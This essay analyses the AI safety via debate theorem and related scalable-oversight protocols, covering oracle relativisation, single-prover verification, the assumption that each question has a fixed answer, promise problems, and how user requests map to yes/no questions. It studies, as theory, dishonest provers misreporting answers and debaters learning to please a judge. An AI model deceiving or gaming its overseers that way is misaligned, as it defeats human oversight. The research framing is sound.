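The debate theorem does relativise. In the snapshot game from the proof, Alice and Bob narrow their disagreement to a single step of a program. If the program queries an oracle at that step, the judge makes the same query and compares the answers, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

This depends on three conditions. First, the queries must be short enough for the judge to write out. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition, the program writes each query on the same tape it uses for memory, so the query counts toward the memory limit and stays polynomial in length. If queries went on a separate tape with no limit, the program could ask an exponentially long question despite its memory limit, and the judge couldn't read it. Second, the oracle must give everyone the same answer to a query every time. If the client changes their mind after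 Bob has named a version, Bob can lose a debate he should have won. Third, the debaters need access to the oracle, because unlimited computing power won't tell Bob what a particular client dislikes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues interpret this access as the models' learned ability to predict people's answers, while the judge's queries go to real people.

### Getting by without a second debater

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, at least one of them truthful, and that this may be unrealistic. They therefore looked for single-prover proofs that work with an oracle, knowing that Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already shown that no such proof could cover every computation efficiently.

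The two routes can require very different amounts of checking when a computation's result depends on every answer. Suppose a person has made 1,000 unrelated yes/no judgements, and the question is whether the number of yeses is even. A prover can reverse the result by misreporting any one judgement, so the verifier has to check nearly all 1,000. In a debate, Alice lists the 1,000 answers, Bob points to one she has misreported, and the judge asks the person about that one.

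Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by restricting the computation or the oracle. They call a computation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output. Suppose an assessment draws on 100,000 human judgements and is robust at the 1% level. To reverse the outcome by misreporting judgements, a prover has to falsify more than 1,000 of them. A verifier who checks 300 at random has a more than 95% chance of catching at least one false judgement.

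The full protocol must do more than this because later questions may depend on earlier answers. For example, an assessor might ask about a penalty clause only after someone has judged the deadline unrealistic. A dishonest prover could then report a true answer to a question that should never have come up. It could also change its list after learning which items the verifier wants to see. To prevent both, the prover must first send a checksum, a short summary computed from the whole list. It must then show, level by level, that each question follows from the earlier answers and that the list matches the checksum. If the questions form d levels of dependence, the verifier needs roughly d/ε queries, ignoring confidence factors and smaller terms, even against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power. If the prover is limited to polynomial time, a cryptographic version needs only about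 1/ε queries.

Chen and colleagues think it is natural to require human judgement to be robust in this sense, because people make mistakes and an outcome that depends on a few of their answers doesn't mean much. They suggest asking several people and taking the majority. This is reasonable for an overall quality score, but it fits their own opening example badly, because the verifier there has to establish that *every* passage of a long legal contract is correct, so one bad passage changes the outcome. Asking more people hardly helps. If nine people judge each of 10,000 passages, changing five answers about the same passage can reverse the verdict, and that is less than 0.01% of the 90,000 answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same contract example and mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

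The other restriction requires the oracle itself to be a low-degree polynomial. The verifier can then ask it for values such as f(5, 3), and Chen and colleagues' protocol needs only one query. This protocol, too, is secure only against provers limited to polynomial time. Chen and colleagues point out that any database of yes/no entries can be extended to such a polynomial. The weighted sum for f(5, 3) is a small example. Someone who holds the whole database can compute the extension, but nobody holds a table of a client's reactions to 2¹⁰⁰ contracts, so this version suits stored records much better than human judgement.

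Debate is still useful despite these results, even for robust computations. Li and colleagues show that robustness is a special case of the low sensitivity that their debate protocol requires, with ρ at most about 1/ε. They also note that Chen and colleagues' protocol needs the whole computation laid out as a fixed circuit before it starts, whereas debaters can break a claim into subclaims as they go. However, Li and colleagues' proof that no protocol can do much better than ρᵈ doesn't cover polynomial oracles, because it assumes the oracle has no structure a protocol could use.

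### How people came to link the two theorems

In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues prove their result from quantified formulas and describe PSPACE as the class of "polynomial length adversarial games". Neither the original version nor the revised one mentions interactive proofs or Shamir's theorem.

The earliest comparison of the two routes by a debate researcher appears to be in the slides for an April 2019 talk, *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019). Irving warned that one agent could reach PSPACE through IP = PSPACE, but only by "nasty finite field constructions", the kind of arithmetic used in sum-check. He recommended that complexity analogies for AI safety should relativise. He also worried that a system that has learned to play well on reasonable Go boards will probably play badly after the algebra has scrambled the board into something no player has ever seen.

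Later descriptions were looser. In June 2022, Aaronson reported in *OpenAI!* that AI safety researchers were keener on complexity theory than he was and wanted to discuss whether IP = PSPACE could help people verify a powerful AI. He answered that it might, with more work, and credited Christiano, his former student, with bringing such analogies into the field. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that training methods correspond at a high level to interactive proofs and gave debate as the prime example, but explained why the classical theorems fail with human judgement. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) cites the 2018 paper as work "connecting debate protocols to interactive proofs". By 2026, Chen and colleagues were defining debate as a model of interactive proofs with two competing provers.

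This broader definition is legitimate because, in both settings, a weak verifier gets reliable answers from strong parties it doesn't trust, and both reach PSPACE. But it is a mistake to infer that debate works because IP = PSPACE. A reader who does so may wrongly expect the 2018 protocol to use random questions to catch a liar when Bob can't. The reader may also wrongly conclude that debate breaks down when the judge consults a person, although the oracle argument defeats only the single-prover theorem.

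### What a correct verdict means

Both theorems measure success by two conditions, *completeness* and *soundness*, and both conditions refer to a language L. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define them for debate as follows:

- **Completeness:** if the input is in L, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** if the input is not in L, Alice wins with probability at most s against an honest Bob, whatever she does.

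Here c must be above one half and s below it. In the 2018 theorem, c = 1 and s = 0. An interactive proof doesn't need Bob. Its verifier must accept an honest prover when the input is in L and reject almost any attempt to cheat when it isn't. In the sum-check example, c = 1 and s is about 0.02. If a protocol has only c = 2/3 and s = 1/3, running it 101 times independently and taking the majority verdict gives the right answer more than 99.9% of the time.

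The order in which the players choose their strategies can matter. The definition above requires one honest Bob who does well against every Alice, while Gezer's version of soundness requires only that for every prover, some refuter beats it. In a finite game where both players see every move and have unlimited computing power, the two versions are equivalent, because Bob can find a strategy that is best against everyone by working backward from the end. With limited computing power, they can differ. Li and colleagues criticise the earlier prover-estimator protocol because its winning Bob may depend in complicated ways on the particular Alice he faces, which they expect to make it harder to train systems to play that way.

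These definitions all take L as given. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson raises this as an obvious difficulty for applying theorems like IP = PSPACE to AI safety. The theorems presuppose a mathematical statement whose truth the verifier wants to check, and nobody knows how to write "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" as such a statement. Aaronson suggests that writing it down might be 90% of the problem.

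An oracle removes part of this difficulty for debate. The judge can ask the client, so nobody has to express the client's taste in contracts as a formula. L can then be the set of contracts that the client would accept in every version. But the client's answer to each possible question must still be fixed before Alice and Bob begin. Otherwise, there is no fact about whether a given contract belongs to L, and completeness and soundness don't determine which debater should win.

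## Stating what the theorem assumes about the right answer

The client in the contract example needed every possible question to have a settled answer before Alice and Bob began. The PSPACE theorem makes the same *fixed-truth assumption* about every question it covers: each has one yes/no answer, which exists before the debate and doesn't depend on it. The theorem doesn't list this as a condition because the word "language" already implies it. A language is a set of strings, and a string either belongs to a set or doesn't.

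### The language comes first

The theorem says that for any problem L in PSPACE, "we can choose a polynomial time judge" so that optimal play solves L. In the proof, Irving and colleagues take L as given. They then use the textbook theorem on quantified formulas to find a judge H and a number of statements such that

q ∈ L if and only if ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) = 1.

The left side is the truth about question q, and the right side is the condition under which Alice can force a win. The proof uses the truth only through "q ∈ L" and doesn't depend on where L came from. For prime counting, L follows from the definition of "prime", which mathematicians had settled long before anyone needed a judge, so a designer can build a judge to fit it. The designer has no such set to match when the question is a choice between Alaska and Bali.

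One judge can serve every problem in PSPACE if each question comes with a program that computes its answer and a limit on the program's memory. The debaters play the snapshot game, and the judge runs a single step of the program. Because running one step takes only modest skill, this gives some support to the 2018 paper's claim that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits debate in practice. But the program supplied with the question determines the right answer. To supply one for "Should I take this job?", a user would have to specify exactly what makes a job worth taking.

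### The language a judge defines

In practice, the judge usually comes first. A company has to use the people it has available, rather than a judge designed for a particular language. So we can start from a given judge and ask which language a debate decides.

Fix a judge H and the number of statements. Let L_H be the set of questions on which Alice can force a win. As in the formula game, one debater can always force a win, so Bob can do so on every question outside L_H. In their February 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise observe that the judge's verdicts completely determine which function a debate computes. If Alice makes a one-bit statement and Bob replies with one bit, for example, then q is in L_H exactly when

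(H(q, 0, 0) and H(q, 0, 1)) or (H(q, 1, 0) and H(q, 1, 1)).

The "or" is Alice's choice, and each "and" covers both of Bob's replies.

Optimal debate before H always decides L_H, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that L_H matches the truth. It shows that for every L in PSPACE there is some judge H with L_H = L, without establishing whether a particular judge satisfies this.

Suppose a judge rules for Alice whenever she cites a real study, whatever Bob replies. Alice can always find a study to cite, so L_H contains every question, including both "Is 9 prime?" and "Is 9 not prime?" Bob loses the debate on the first question even if he points out that 9 is 3 × 3.

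A more careful judge might require the study to address the question, let both debaters cite one, and side with whoever cites the larger study. Suppose the largest study of a sleep supplement has 900 participants and finds that the supplement works, while twelve smaller studies find that it doesn't. Alice cites the large study and wins. L_H is now the set of questions on which the largest relevant study supports "yes". This set is probably closer to the truth, but it is wrong whenever the largest study is wrong. Both judges apply their rules perfectly, and both can run in polynomial time.

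### Dropping one clause at a time

The fixed-truth assumption combines several conditions, and the theorem also needs a judge who applies the final test correctly. An everyday question can break each of these:

| Clause | A question that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Every input has an answer | "Does the 9:15 to Leeds stop at York?", when there is no 9:15 |
| There are only two answers | "What should I cook tonight?" |
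| The answer doesn't vary with the user, the judge or the time | "Is it warm enough to eat outside?" |
| The debate doesn't change the answer | "Will Dad be surprised by the party?", when Dad is the judge |
| The judge's final check is free of error | "Does this restaurant bill add up?", when the judge is bad at arithmetic |

The debate always produces a winner, even when the question has no answer, as with the train that doesn't exist. A verdict is therefore no evidence that an answer exists. Repeating the debate doesn't help, because optimal debaters before the same judge will produce the same winner every time.

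**More than two answers.** A debate's answer is a single bit, which can't name a dish, so someone has to turn a request for dinner ideas into yes/no questions. A third answer such as "too hard to settle" is easier to handle. Irving and colleagues consider a game that may last longer than the debate, which stops after 100 moves. We can hold one debate on whether the first player can force a win within 100 moves and another on whether the second player can. If both answers are no, neither player can force a win in that time. The theorem covers both debates because "within 100 moves" has an exact meaning.

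The 2018 paper also lets a debater argue that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare, and treats this as admitting ignorance. But if two holidays really can't be ranked, the question of which is better has no answer, whereas someone who can't see to the end of a long game is ignorant of an answer that exists.

**An answer that varies.** The string "Is it warm enough to eat outside?" can't belong to L in June and not in December. The usual remedy is to add the missing details to the question, as in "Is 16 °C warm enough for Priya to eat lunch outside on 3 May?" This works for the user and the date if Priya's preferences on that day are settled. It is less useful when the answer depends on the judge. If we add the judge's name and count as correct whatever that judge would conclude after an optimal debate, L is L_H by definition, and the verdict can't be wrong only because we no longer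 compare it with anything else.

A debate can change the right answer to its own question. If Dad is asked to judge whether the party will surprise him, he learns about the party from the question and will no longer be surprised. Asking whether he would have been surprised if nobody had mentioned the party restores a fixed answer.

Preferences are harder, because the user may care about what they will want after hearing the arguments. Suppose the question is "Do I want to change jobs?" Alice can mention the salary or the colleagues, and Bob can mention the commute or the hours. The user wants the new job after hearing about salary and commute, or about colleagues and hours, but not after the other two combinations. If Bob speaks last, he answers "salary" with "hours" and "colleagues" with "commute", and the user doesn't want the job. If Alice speaks last, she answers "commute" with "salary"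 and "hours" with "colleagues", and the user wants it. The result depends on who speaks last, even though the user reports their wishes truthfully in every case. These debates test whether Alice can persuade the user to change jobs, which may not be what the user meant to ask.

In the prime-counting debate, a judge's error about a single number can make the verdict wrong. There are 6 primes below 16, but suppose the judge believes that 15 is also prime. Alice claims there are 7 and always assigns the extra prime to the half that contains 15. If Bob always picks that half, he ends up at 15 and the judge sides with Alice. If he ever picks the other half, her count there is correct, so she still wins. If she claimed the true total of 6, she would lose to an optimal Bob. Optimal play therefore produces the wrong verdict every time, and one such error would have the same effect on a range of 2¹⁰⁰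 numbers.

Random mistakes are much less harmful because debaters can exploit only the errors they can predict. If the judge errs unpredictably on one check in 16, the honest debater still wins 15 debates out of 16 on average, and a majority vote over repeated debates makes a wrong result unlikely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) leave for future work protocols that reduce systematic human error.

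The final check also fails if the judge can't see what determines the answer. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin is never revealed. The coin flip has a definite answer, but the judge's verdict can't depend on it. The theorem avoids this problem because the question string q contains everything that determines whether q is in L.

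### Promise problems

Complexity theorists have a standard way to drop the requirement that every input have an answer. *On Promise Problems* (Goldreich, 2005) defines a *promise problem* as a division of all strings into those with the answer yes, those with the answer no, and those disallowed. The yes and no strings together form the *promise*. An algorithm that solves the problem must answer correctly on every string in the promise and may do anything on the disallowed strings. An ordinary decision problem is the special case with no disallowed strings.

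The idea comes from Even, Selman and Yacobi, who wanted to define what it means to break a code (*The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography*, 1984). Suppose an attacker has a public key and an encrypted message. The attacker can pick a number and ask whether the hidden message, read as a number, is at most that large. Anyone who can always answer such questions can find a 100-bit message by halving the range about 100 times. But the questions make sense only if the key is genuine and the encrypted text contains a message.

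A method that outputs garbage on fake keys still breaks the code, because attackers only care about real messages. If theorists required the answer "no" for every fake key, the method would also have to recognise the fakes. Recognising them might be hard even if reading real messages was easy, so the code could look secure when it wasn't.

Goldreich therefore objects to answering "no" for badly formed inputs, and to treating each of them as some fixed valid input. Both conventions obscure what the problem is about. For the missing 9:15, "no" suggests that a train passes through York without stopping. The conventions also cause trouble when the promise is hard to check. For example, nobody knows a fast general way to recognise networks that have a round trip visiting every point exactly once. If the promise is that the network has such a trip, answering "no" for all other networks could make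 an easy problem hard.

Even and colleagues call a language a *solution* if it gives the right answer on every input that satisfies the promise. Suppose the 9:05 stops at York, the 9:40 doesn't, and there is no 9:15 or 9:20. A solution must contain the 9:05 and leave out the 9:40, but it may include either, both or neither of the missing trains. This gives four solutions, and each further missing train doubles the number.

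We can now apply the debate theorem to a promise problem if at least one of its solutions is in PSPACE. We choose such a solution as L and build a judge for it:

- If the answer is yes, Alice can force a win.
- If the answer is no, Bob can force a win.
- If the input is outside the promise, one of them can still force a win, but the theorem gives that result no meaning.

Two designers who chose different solutions could build judges that agree on every real train but give opposite verdicts on the 9:15. Neither judge would be faulty, and neither's output would show that the train doesn't exist. To find that out, the user has to hold a separate debate on whether there is a 9:15 to Leeds. This is easy with a timetable but much harder when the promise is "this question has a right answer", because nobody has specified the language of questions that have one.

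Disallowed inputs can also turn up in the middle of an argument. Goldreich explains that a procedure that consults a solver for a promise problem must reach the right result no matter how the solver answers disallowed queries. Suppose a traveller wants to know whether the 9:15 will get them to York. An argument that checks only whether the 9:15 stops there could end in "yes" for a train that doesn't exist. Also checking whether the 9:15 runs prevents this, because the second check fails whatever the answer to the first.

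A promise excludes only the inputs that have no answer. Each remaining input must still have exactly one answer, which must stay the same throughout the debate.

### How the papers word the assumption

| Date | Paper | What it takes as the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Irving and colleagues | Membership in a problem L in PSPACE, given before anyone chooses the judge |
| 2024 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | A yes or no answer to a problem in natural language, which may depend on human judgement |
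| 2025 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Membership in the set of inputs whose answer is "yes", with human judgement as the "ground-truth oracle" |
| February 2026 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | The value of a "fixed Boolean function" that both debaters and the judge know |
| October 2026 | Li and colleagues | Membership in a language L, where being in L means that the correct answer is "yes" |

Some later wordings sound more like ordinary questions, but they all describe a rule that assigns yes or no to every input.

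The 2024 paper on doubly-efficient debate comes closest to relaxing this assumption, because it lets the oracle answer at random, as a varying pool of human raters might. But a randomised program decides a language only if it outputs "yes" with probability above 2/3 on every input in the language and below 1/3 on every other input. Suppose the program just asks one rater and repeats the answer. If 90% of raters would say yes to a question, the program meets the condition on that question. If raters split evenly, it outputs "yes" half the time, so it doesn't decide any language whose inputs include that question. The definition therefore allows for noisy raters but still requires each question to have an answer.

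The October 2026 paper begins with a task that doesn't obviously meet this requirement. An AI agent carries out a social science project in which, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, many decisions have several plausible options. For a claim from the project, they use the majority rule from the 99-paper example, which gives the claim a definite truth value as long as each paper has one. The protocol guarantees only that the verdict is correct under this rule, so a reader who thinks the literature is biased could accept the whole proof and still reject the verdict.

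### The caveats in the 2018 paper

Irving and colleagues described their complexity arguments as "analogies only" because they didn't expect practical machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE. That caveat is about the debaters' abilities, not the right answer. In their list of future work, they also noted that the theory treats judges as "limited but free of error" and called for more refined models.

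"AI safety via debate" also acknowledges that it has no definition of honesty to build on. It considers rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but objects that without such a definition they could agree on a consistent set of lies. The game therefore makes the debaters compete, but the judge still determines what counts as exposing a lie.

The theorem suggests that a sufficiently sophisticated judge could handle complex questions under simple conditions. In discussing whether honesty is the best policy, Irving and colleagues warn that this may fail when AI systems need powerful but informal reasoning, or "if humans cannot formalize their criteria for judgment". Of their caveats, this one bears most directly on the assumption that every question has a fixed answer.

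"AI safety via debate" includes the example of a judgement that combines several kinds of evidence. A debater can summarise the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the parts combine by a simple operation such as addition, as counts of primes do, but the paper leaves open whether it works in general. Someone choosing a flat has to weigh the rent against the light and the noise, and may have no rule for doing so. In that case, a debate can establish the rent and how noisy the street is, but there is no language L from which to build a judge for "Is this the right flat for me?"

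## Turning a user's request into a yes/no question

The PSPACE theorem covers only yes/no questions about whether a string belongs to a language. To apply it to a request for help choosing a flat or a holiday, someone must first turn the request into yes/no questions, and there are several ways to do this. "Where should I go on vacation?" is a good test case because Irving and colleagues take it through a whole debate.

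### The holiday debate

Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bob. Alice then says that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska seem like the obvious choice until Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge shouldn't stop as soon as the answer seems obvious, because a later statement may change it.

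The debaters leave out most of what a travel guide would include, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's mild summers. They also can't change their answers. If Alice responds to Bali by suggesting Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. People planning a trip together would switch freely, but this debate is meant to train the opening answer. After training, the assistant can name a destination without a debate.

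Whether the passport will arrive in time has a fixed answer, but it matters only because the judge already prefers Bali to Alaska if both are possible. Neither debater argued for that preference. If the judge had preferred Alaska, Alice would have been ahead from the start and had no reason to mention the passport.

This game is *free-response*, meaning that the debaters can name any destination. A win for Bob shows only that the judge preferred Bali to Alaska after hearing the arguments. In the theorem, a win for Bob means "no" to a question that someone fixed in advance. To connect the two, a designer has to add:

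- a format that turns every possible answer into a string of limited length;
- a rule that fixes the right verdict for every yes/no question about those strings;
- a procedure for getting from the verdicts back to a destination.

The format is easy. The rule and the procedure depend on which yes/no question the designer chooses.

| Yes/no question | What the designer must supply | What the user may lose | Debates for a 100-page report |
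|---|---|---|---|
| Is this answer acceptable? | A pass mark | The difference between a passable answer and an excellent one | 1 |
| Is A better than B? | A comparison in which some answer is unbeaten | Any assurance that the best answer is good enough | 1 |
| Does an acceptable answer begin this way? | A pass mark | The same as with a pass mark, plus a great deal of time | About 2 million |

### "Is this answer acceptable?"

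Here Alice proposes an answer, and the debate is about whether it meets a standard. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work on doubly-efficient debate, her proposal is a *witness*, and the debaters argue about whether a fixed checking procedure would accept it. In their example, a researcher wants a plan for finding out whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The witness is the plan and a justification for each step. The checking procedure goes through the steps, relying on human judgement where necessary, and then carries out the plan. If Bob objects to a step, people have to judge only that step.

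For a holiday, the procedure might check that the trip costs less than £1,500, that the passport will arrive before departure and that the average temperature is at least 25 °C. The language then contains every pair of a request and a destination that passes its checks. Bali and Crete can both pass, because each pair has its own yes/no answer. In the travelling salesman example, the judge should likewise have checked the length of the proposed tour instead of comparing the tour with the clockwise one, which was the only one on the answer sheet.

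The drawback is that Alice gains nothing by exceeding the pass mark, so a dreary hotel within budget wins as surely as a lovely one. The designer can raise the standard, but if it is too high, no holiday passes. If every holiday has a fixed score from 0 to 100 for this user, seven debates can find the highest available score by asking whether any holiday scores at least 50, then at least 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and so on. However, few people could say how a holiday that scores 71 differs from one that scores 72.

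In the result that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove, the honest debaters need only polynomial time, but they receive the witness, here the plan, as an input. The guarantee therefore covers only checking a plan and leaves open whether a model can find one. In the 2018 theorem, Alice has unlimited computing power and can find the plan herself.

### "Is A better than B?"

If the judge can rank any two destinations, the debate needs only two statements, however many destinations there are. Alice names a destination, Bob names another, and the better one wins, with ties going to Alice. If Alice's isn't the best, Bob can name a better one and win, so Alice has to open with the best. Irving and colleagues contrast debate with *amplification*, a related method in which a system breaks a question into smaller ones and answers those first. In its basic form, amplification would need about 20 levels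 to choose among a million destinations, just as a knockout tournament would need about 20 rounds.

The corresponding yes/no question is whether there is a destination a such that, for all destinations b, a is at least as good as b. It has the same form as the question about closing 50 Facebook accounts. The theorem covers it as long as "at least as good as" is a fixed relation that the judge can check. The designer doesn't need to set a pass mark, but the winner may be a bad choice, since one trip wins even if the user can't afford any of them.

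Comparison also requires an option that no other option beats, and there may not be one. Suppose three friends are planning a trip and vote on each pair of destinations:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Alaska | Bali | Crete |
| Ben | Bali | Crete | Alaska |
| Cleo | Crete | Alaska | Bali |

Ana and Cleo prefer Alaska to Bali, Ana and Ben prefer Bali to Crete, and Ben and Cleo prefer Crete to Alaska. Each friend has a consistent ranking, but the group's majority preferences form a cycle, which Condorcet showed was possible in the eighteenth century. One person's preferences can also form a cycle if they compare holidays on price, scenery and travel time, and pick whichever wins on two of the three.

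Now every opening answer loses, because Bob can answer Alaska with Crete, Bali with Alaska and Crete with Bali. Alice has no reason to prefer one opening to another, so the winning destination depends on her arbitrary choice. If both debaters have to answer at the same time, Bob loses the advantage of speaking second, but the game becomes rock-paper-scissors. Optimal play is then to pick among the three destinations at random with equal probability.

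The PSPACE theorem still holds here. The question "Is there a destination that no other destination beats?" has the fixed answer "no", and Bob wins the debate. But that answer doesn't tell the friends where to go, which is what they wanted to know. A circle causes no problem if a destination outside it beats every destination in it. For example, if all three friends liked Hawaii best, Alice would open with Hawaii and win, even if their other preferences formed a circle.

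*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models the free-response game mathematically. The debaters choose their answers simultaneously and then argue. If they argue optimally, they only need to know which answer beats which when choosing. The model measures a debate's error by how far the winning answer is from the truth. For "Which restaurant should I go to?", this distance could be how dissatisfied the user would be with the winning restaurant.

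Ranking the restaurants by these distances can't produce a cycle, because numbers have an order. If the user's dissatisfaction would be 2 at restaurant A, 5 at B and 9 at C, then A is best. But the judge's comparisons can still form a cycle, for example if the judge sees only the menus and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Optimal debaters then choose each restaurant a third of the time, so the user ends up at the best one only one time in three. The debaters would behave the same way if the user's own preferences were circular, so we can't tell from their play whether a best answer exists.

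### When two options can't be ranked

A user may also be unable to rank two holidays. If Alice argues that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare, Irving and colleagues require Bob to find an advantage of Bali for which Alaska has no offsetting advantage that the judge finds incomparable. Bob fails if he cites Bali's warmth, Alice cites Alaska's glaciers, and the judge cannot weigh one against the other.

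This is different from a tie. A £50 discount on the Bali holiday would break an exact tie, but many people who can't choose between Bali and Alaska would still be unable to choose.

Forcing the judge to pick when it has no clear preference can create a circle. The judge might pick Bali over Alaska, then Alaska over discounted Bali, even though discounted Bali is clearly better than Bali at full price. Each option now loses to another, so Bob, who speaks second, wins again. A safer rule lets Bob win only if he names something clearly better than Alice's choice. Alice can then win with Alaska or discounted Bali, but not with Bali at full price. The user gets a holiday that nothing clearly beats, although there may be others like it.

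### Building the answer one bit at a time

A *search-to-decision reduction* is a standard way in complexity theory to construct an answer using a procedure that returns only yes or no. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on it in a single sentence to extend their definitions from yes/no problems to problems with longer answers. The method is to ask whether some acceptable answer begins with a given string of bits, and then to extend that string one bit at a time.

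Suppose the codes are 00 for Alaska, 01 for Bali, 10 for Crete and 11 for Hawaii, and only Bali and Hawaii are acceptable:

1. Is there an acceptable destination? Yes.
2. Is there one whose code begins with 0? Yes, so the first bit is 0.
3. Is there one whose code begins with 00? No, so the code must be 01, which is Bali.

The user gets Bali instead of Hawaii only because the procedure tries 0 before 1. Although two destinations are acceptable, each question has exactly one right answer. If a program can test acceptability in polynomial space, another program can answer these questions in polynomial space by trying every completion of the code. The theorem therefore covers every step, and in this sense it extends from yes/no problems to plans and reports.

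Kovařík and Carey point out that a question with an n-part answer can be split into n separate debates, but this is safe only if the whole answer is fixed. Suppose the acceptable trips are Alaska in July and Hawaii in January. Separate debates about where and when to go could result in a trip to Alaska in January. Each question therefore has to include the bits of the answer chosen so far.

The main problem is the number of debates. Another request in the 2018 paper is for a 100-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing, the large-scale buying of bonds by central banks. At 2,500 characters a page and eight bits a character, the summary takes about 2 million yes/no questions, with a debate for each. If a person could judge a debate in one minute, this would take 33,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work. An encoding that needed only one bit per character would still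 require 250,000 debates. For a 99% chance of making no mistakes in 2 million debates, the judge could err only about once in 200 million.

Debaters can say more than yes or no. If the question is whether an acceptable report begins with a 0, Alice's obvious proof is to write such a report. The judge then has a complete draft after the first debate and doesn't need the remaining questions. Irving and colleagues propose that each debater start by writing a whole report, then reveal small parts of either report during the debate, so the judge doesn't have to read 100 pages.

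Holding one debate about a finished draft takes far less work, but the designer again has to choose between a pass mark and a comparison. A pass mark of "no mistakes" is too strict. If each page independently has a 95% chance of containing no mistakes, only 0.6% of 100-page reports would pass. With a comparison, the judge may have to weigh an error on page 12 of Alice's report against an omission on page 70 of Bob's, and to do that the judge needs a view of what the report is for.

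If the user also wants the assistant to book the holiday, Irving and colleagues suggest one debate for each action, because the right next step can depend on the result of the last one. Booking a trip might take a few dozen debates. But whether to buy the flight now depends on whether a suitable hotel will be available later, so the judge has to evaluate each action as part of the whole trip.

### Requests that leave out the user

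The question "Where should I go on vacation?" leaves out the budget, the dates, the other travellers and what any of them enjoy. Irving and colleagues allow a question to come with context. For example, "Should we interview Eve?" comes with a résumé and links to past work. The context for a vacation question can include the user's budget and dates.

Without information about the user, two people who type the same words have to get the same answer. If 60% of the people who ask where to go on vacation want a beach and 40% want snow, the best single answer disappoints 40% of them, however well the debaters argue.

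The debaters may not be able to supply the missing information themselves. Kovařík and Carey note that debaters may have imperfect information about the world, which is especially relevant when the answer depends on human preferences. If nobody knows the user's budget, Alice can call Alaska affordable and Bob can call it unaffordable, and they can't reduce their disagreement to a claim the judge can check. A judge who isn't the user may then go by their own budget, and the debaters would learn to please the judge.

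The most useful reply is often another question, such as "When are you going, and how much can you spend?" The free-response game allows this as an opening answer, but it wins only if the judge prefers it to a suggested destination. The judge therefore needs instructions on when asking is better than answering.

A request can be clear and still have many valid answers. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, distinguish how clearly a request is specified from how many valid answers it has. "Which continent is the most diverse?" has few possible answers, and defining "diverse" could leave just one. "Write a poem about AI" is clear but has endless valid answers. Adding details rules out some poems but still leaves endlessly many.

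### What people ask chatbots

Nobody appears to have measured what share of current chatbot requests have one right answer. The closest estimates are about a quarter, and they come from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations.

Kirsten and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label 500 short English questions from this collection. It labelled 288 as having several valid answers and 89 as having infinitely many, which leaves 123, or about 25%, with one valid answer. It also labelled more than 75% of the questions as underspecified. GPT-4o was supposed to count a question as having one valid answer if everyone in a survey would probably give the same answer, but it had to guess what people would say.

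In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found almost the same split with far more data. Their Infinity-Chat dataset contains 26,070 open-ended queries, and they set aside 8,817 closed-ended ones, again about 25% of the total. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both groups drew on WildChat and used GPT-4o as the labeller. Jiang and colleagues also had three people check each of 100 open-ended queries, and the majority agreed with the label for 89. If 11% of all the open-ended queries really have one right answer, and the closed-ended labels are all correct, the share with one answer rises to about a third.

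Both samples leave out long prompts and non-English prompts. Kirsten and colleagues also kept only messages that end in a question mark, which excludes most requests to write something.

*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used trained classifiers to categorize more than 1.8 million prompts from four collections gathered between 2023 and 2025. On average, users sought information in 40% of their turns. About 60% of those turns were analytical, meaning they called for comparison, advice or other reasoning beyond looking something up. This suggests that only about 16% of all turns were factual questions that one reliable source could settle. The share with one right answer could be higher, because the analytical category includes requests for instructions that may have only one correct version, and coding requests belong to a separate category.

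OpenAI has more representative data but sorts it differently. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified messages from about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts. Users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, asked ChatGPT to do something in 40%, and expressed a view or feeling without asking for anything in 11%. By topic, about 29% of messages were for practical guidance, about 24% for seeking information and about 24% for writing.

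Chatterji and colleagues distinguish practical guidance from information by whether the answer depends on the user. Qualifying times for the Boston Marathon should be the same for everyone who asks, whereas a training plan should suit the runner. The share of messages with one right answer may differ from the 24% classed as information, because the information category includes requests for recipes and products to buy, and practical guidance includes tutoring, where a pupil may well ask about a sum with only one answer.

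Use has changed since then. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT perform a task at work as outside it, although asking is still the largest category outside work. Another work with the main title *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) followed 449 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Between their first and last three active months, the share of messages that expressed something rose by 13.7 percentage points, and the share that asked something fell by 10.6. If a message asks for nothing, a designer has no request to turn into a yes/no question. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, still groups messages by topic and purpose, which don't show how many right answers a request has.

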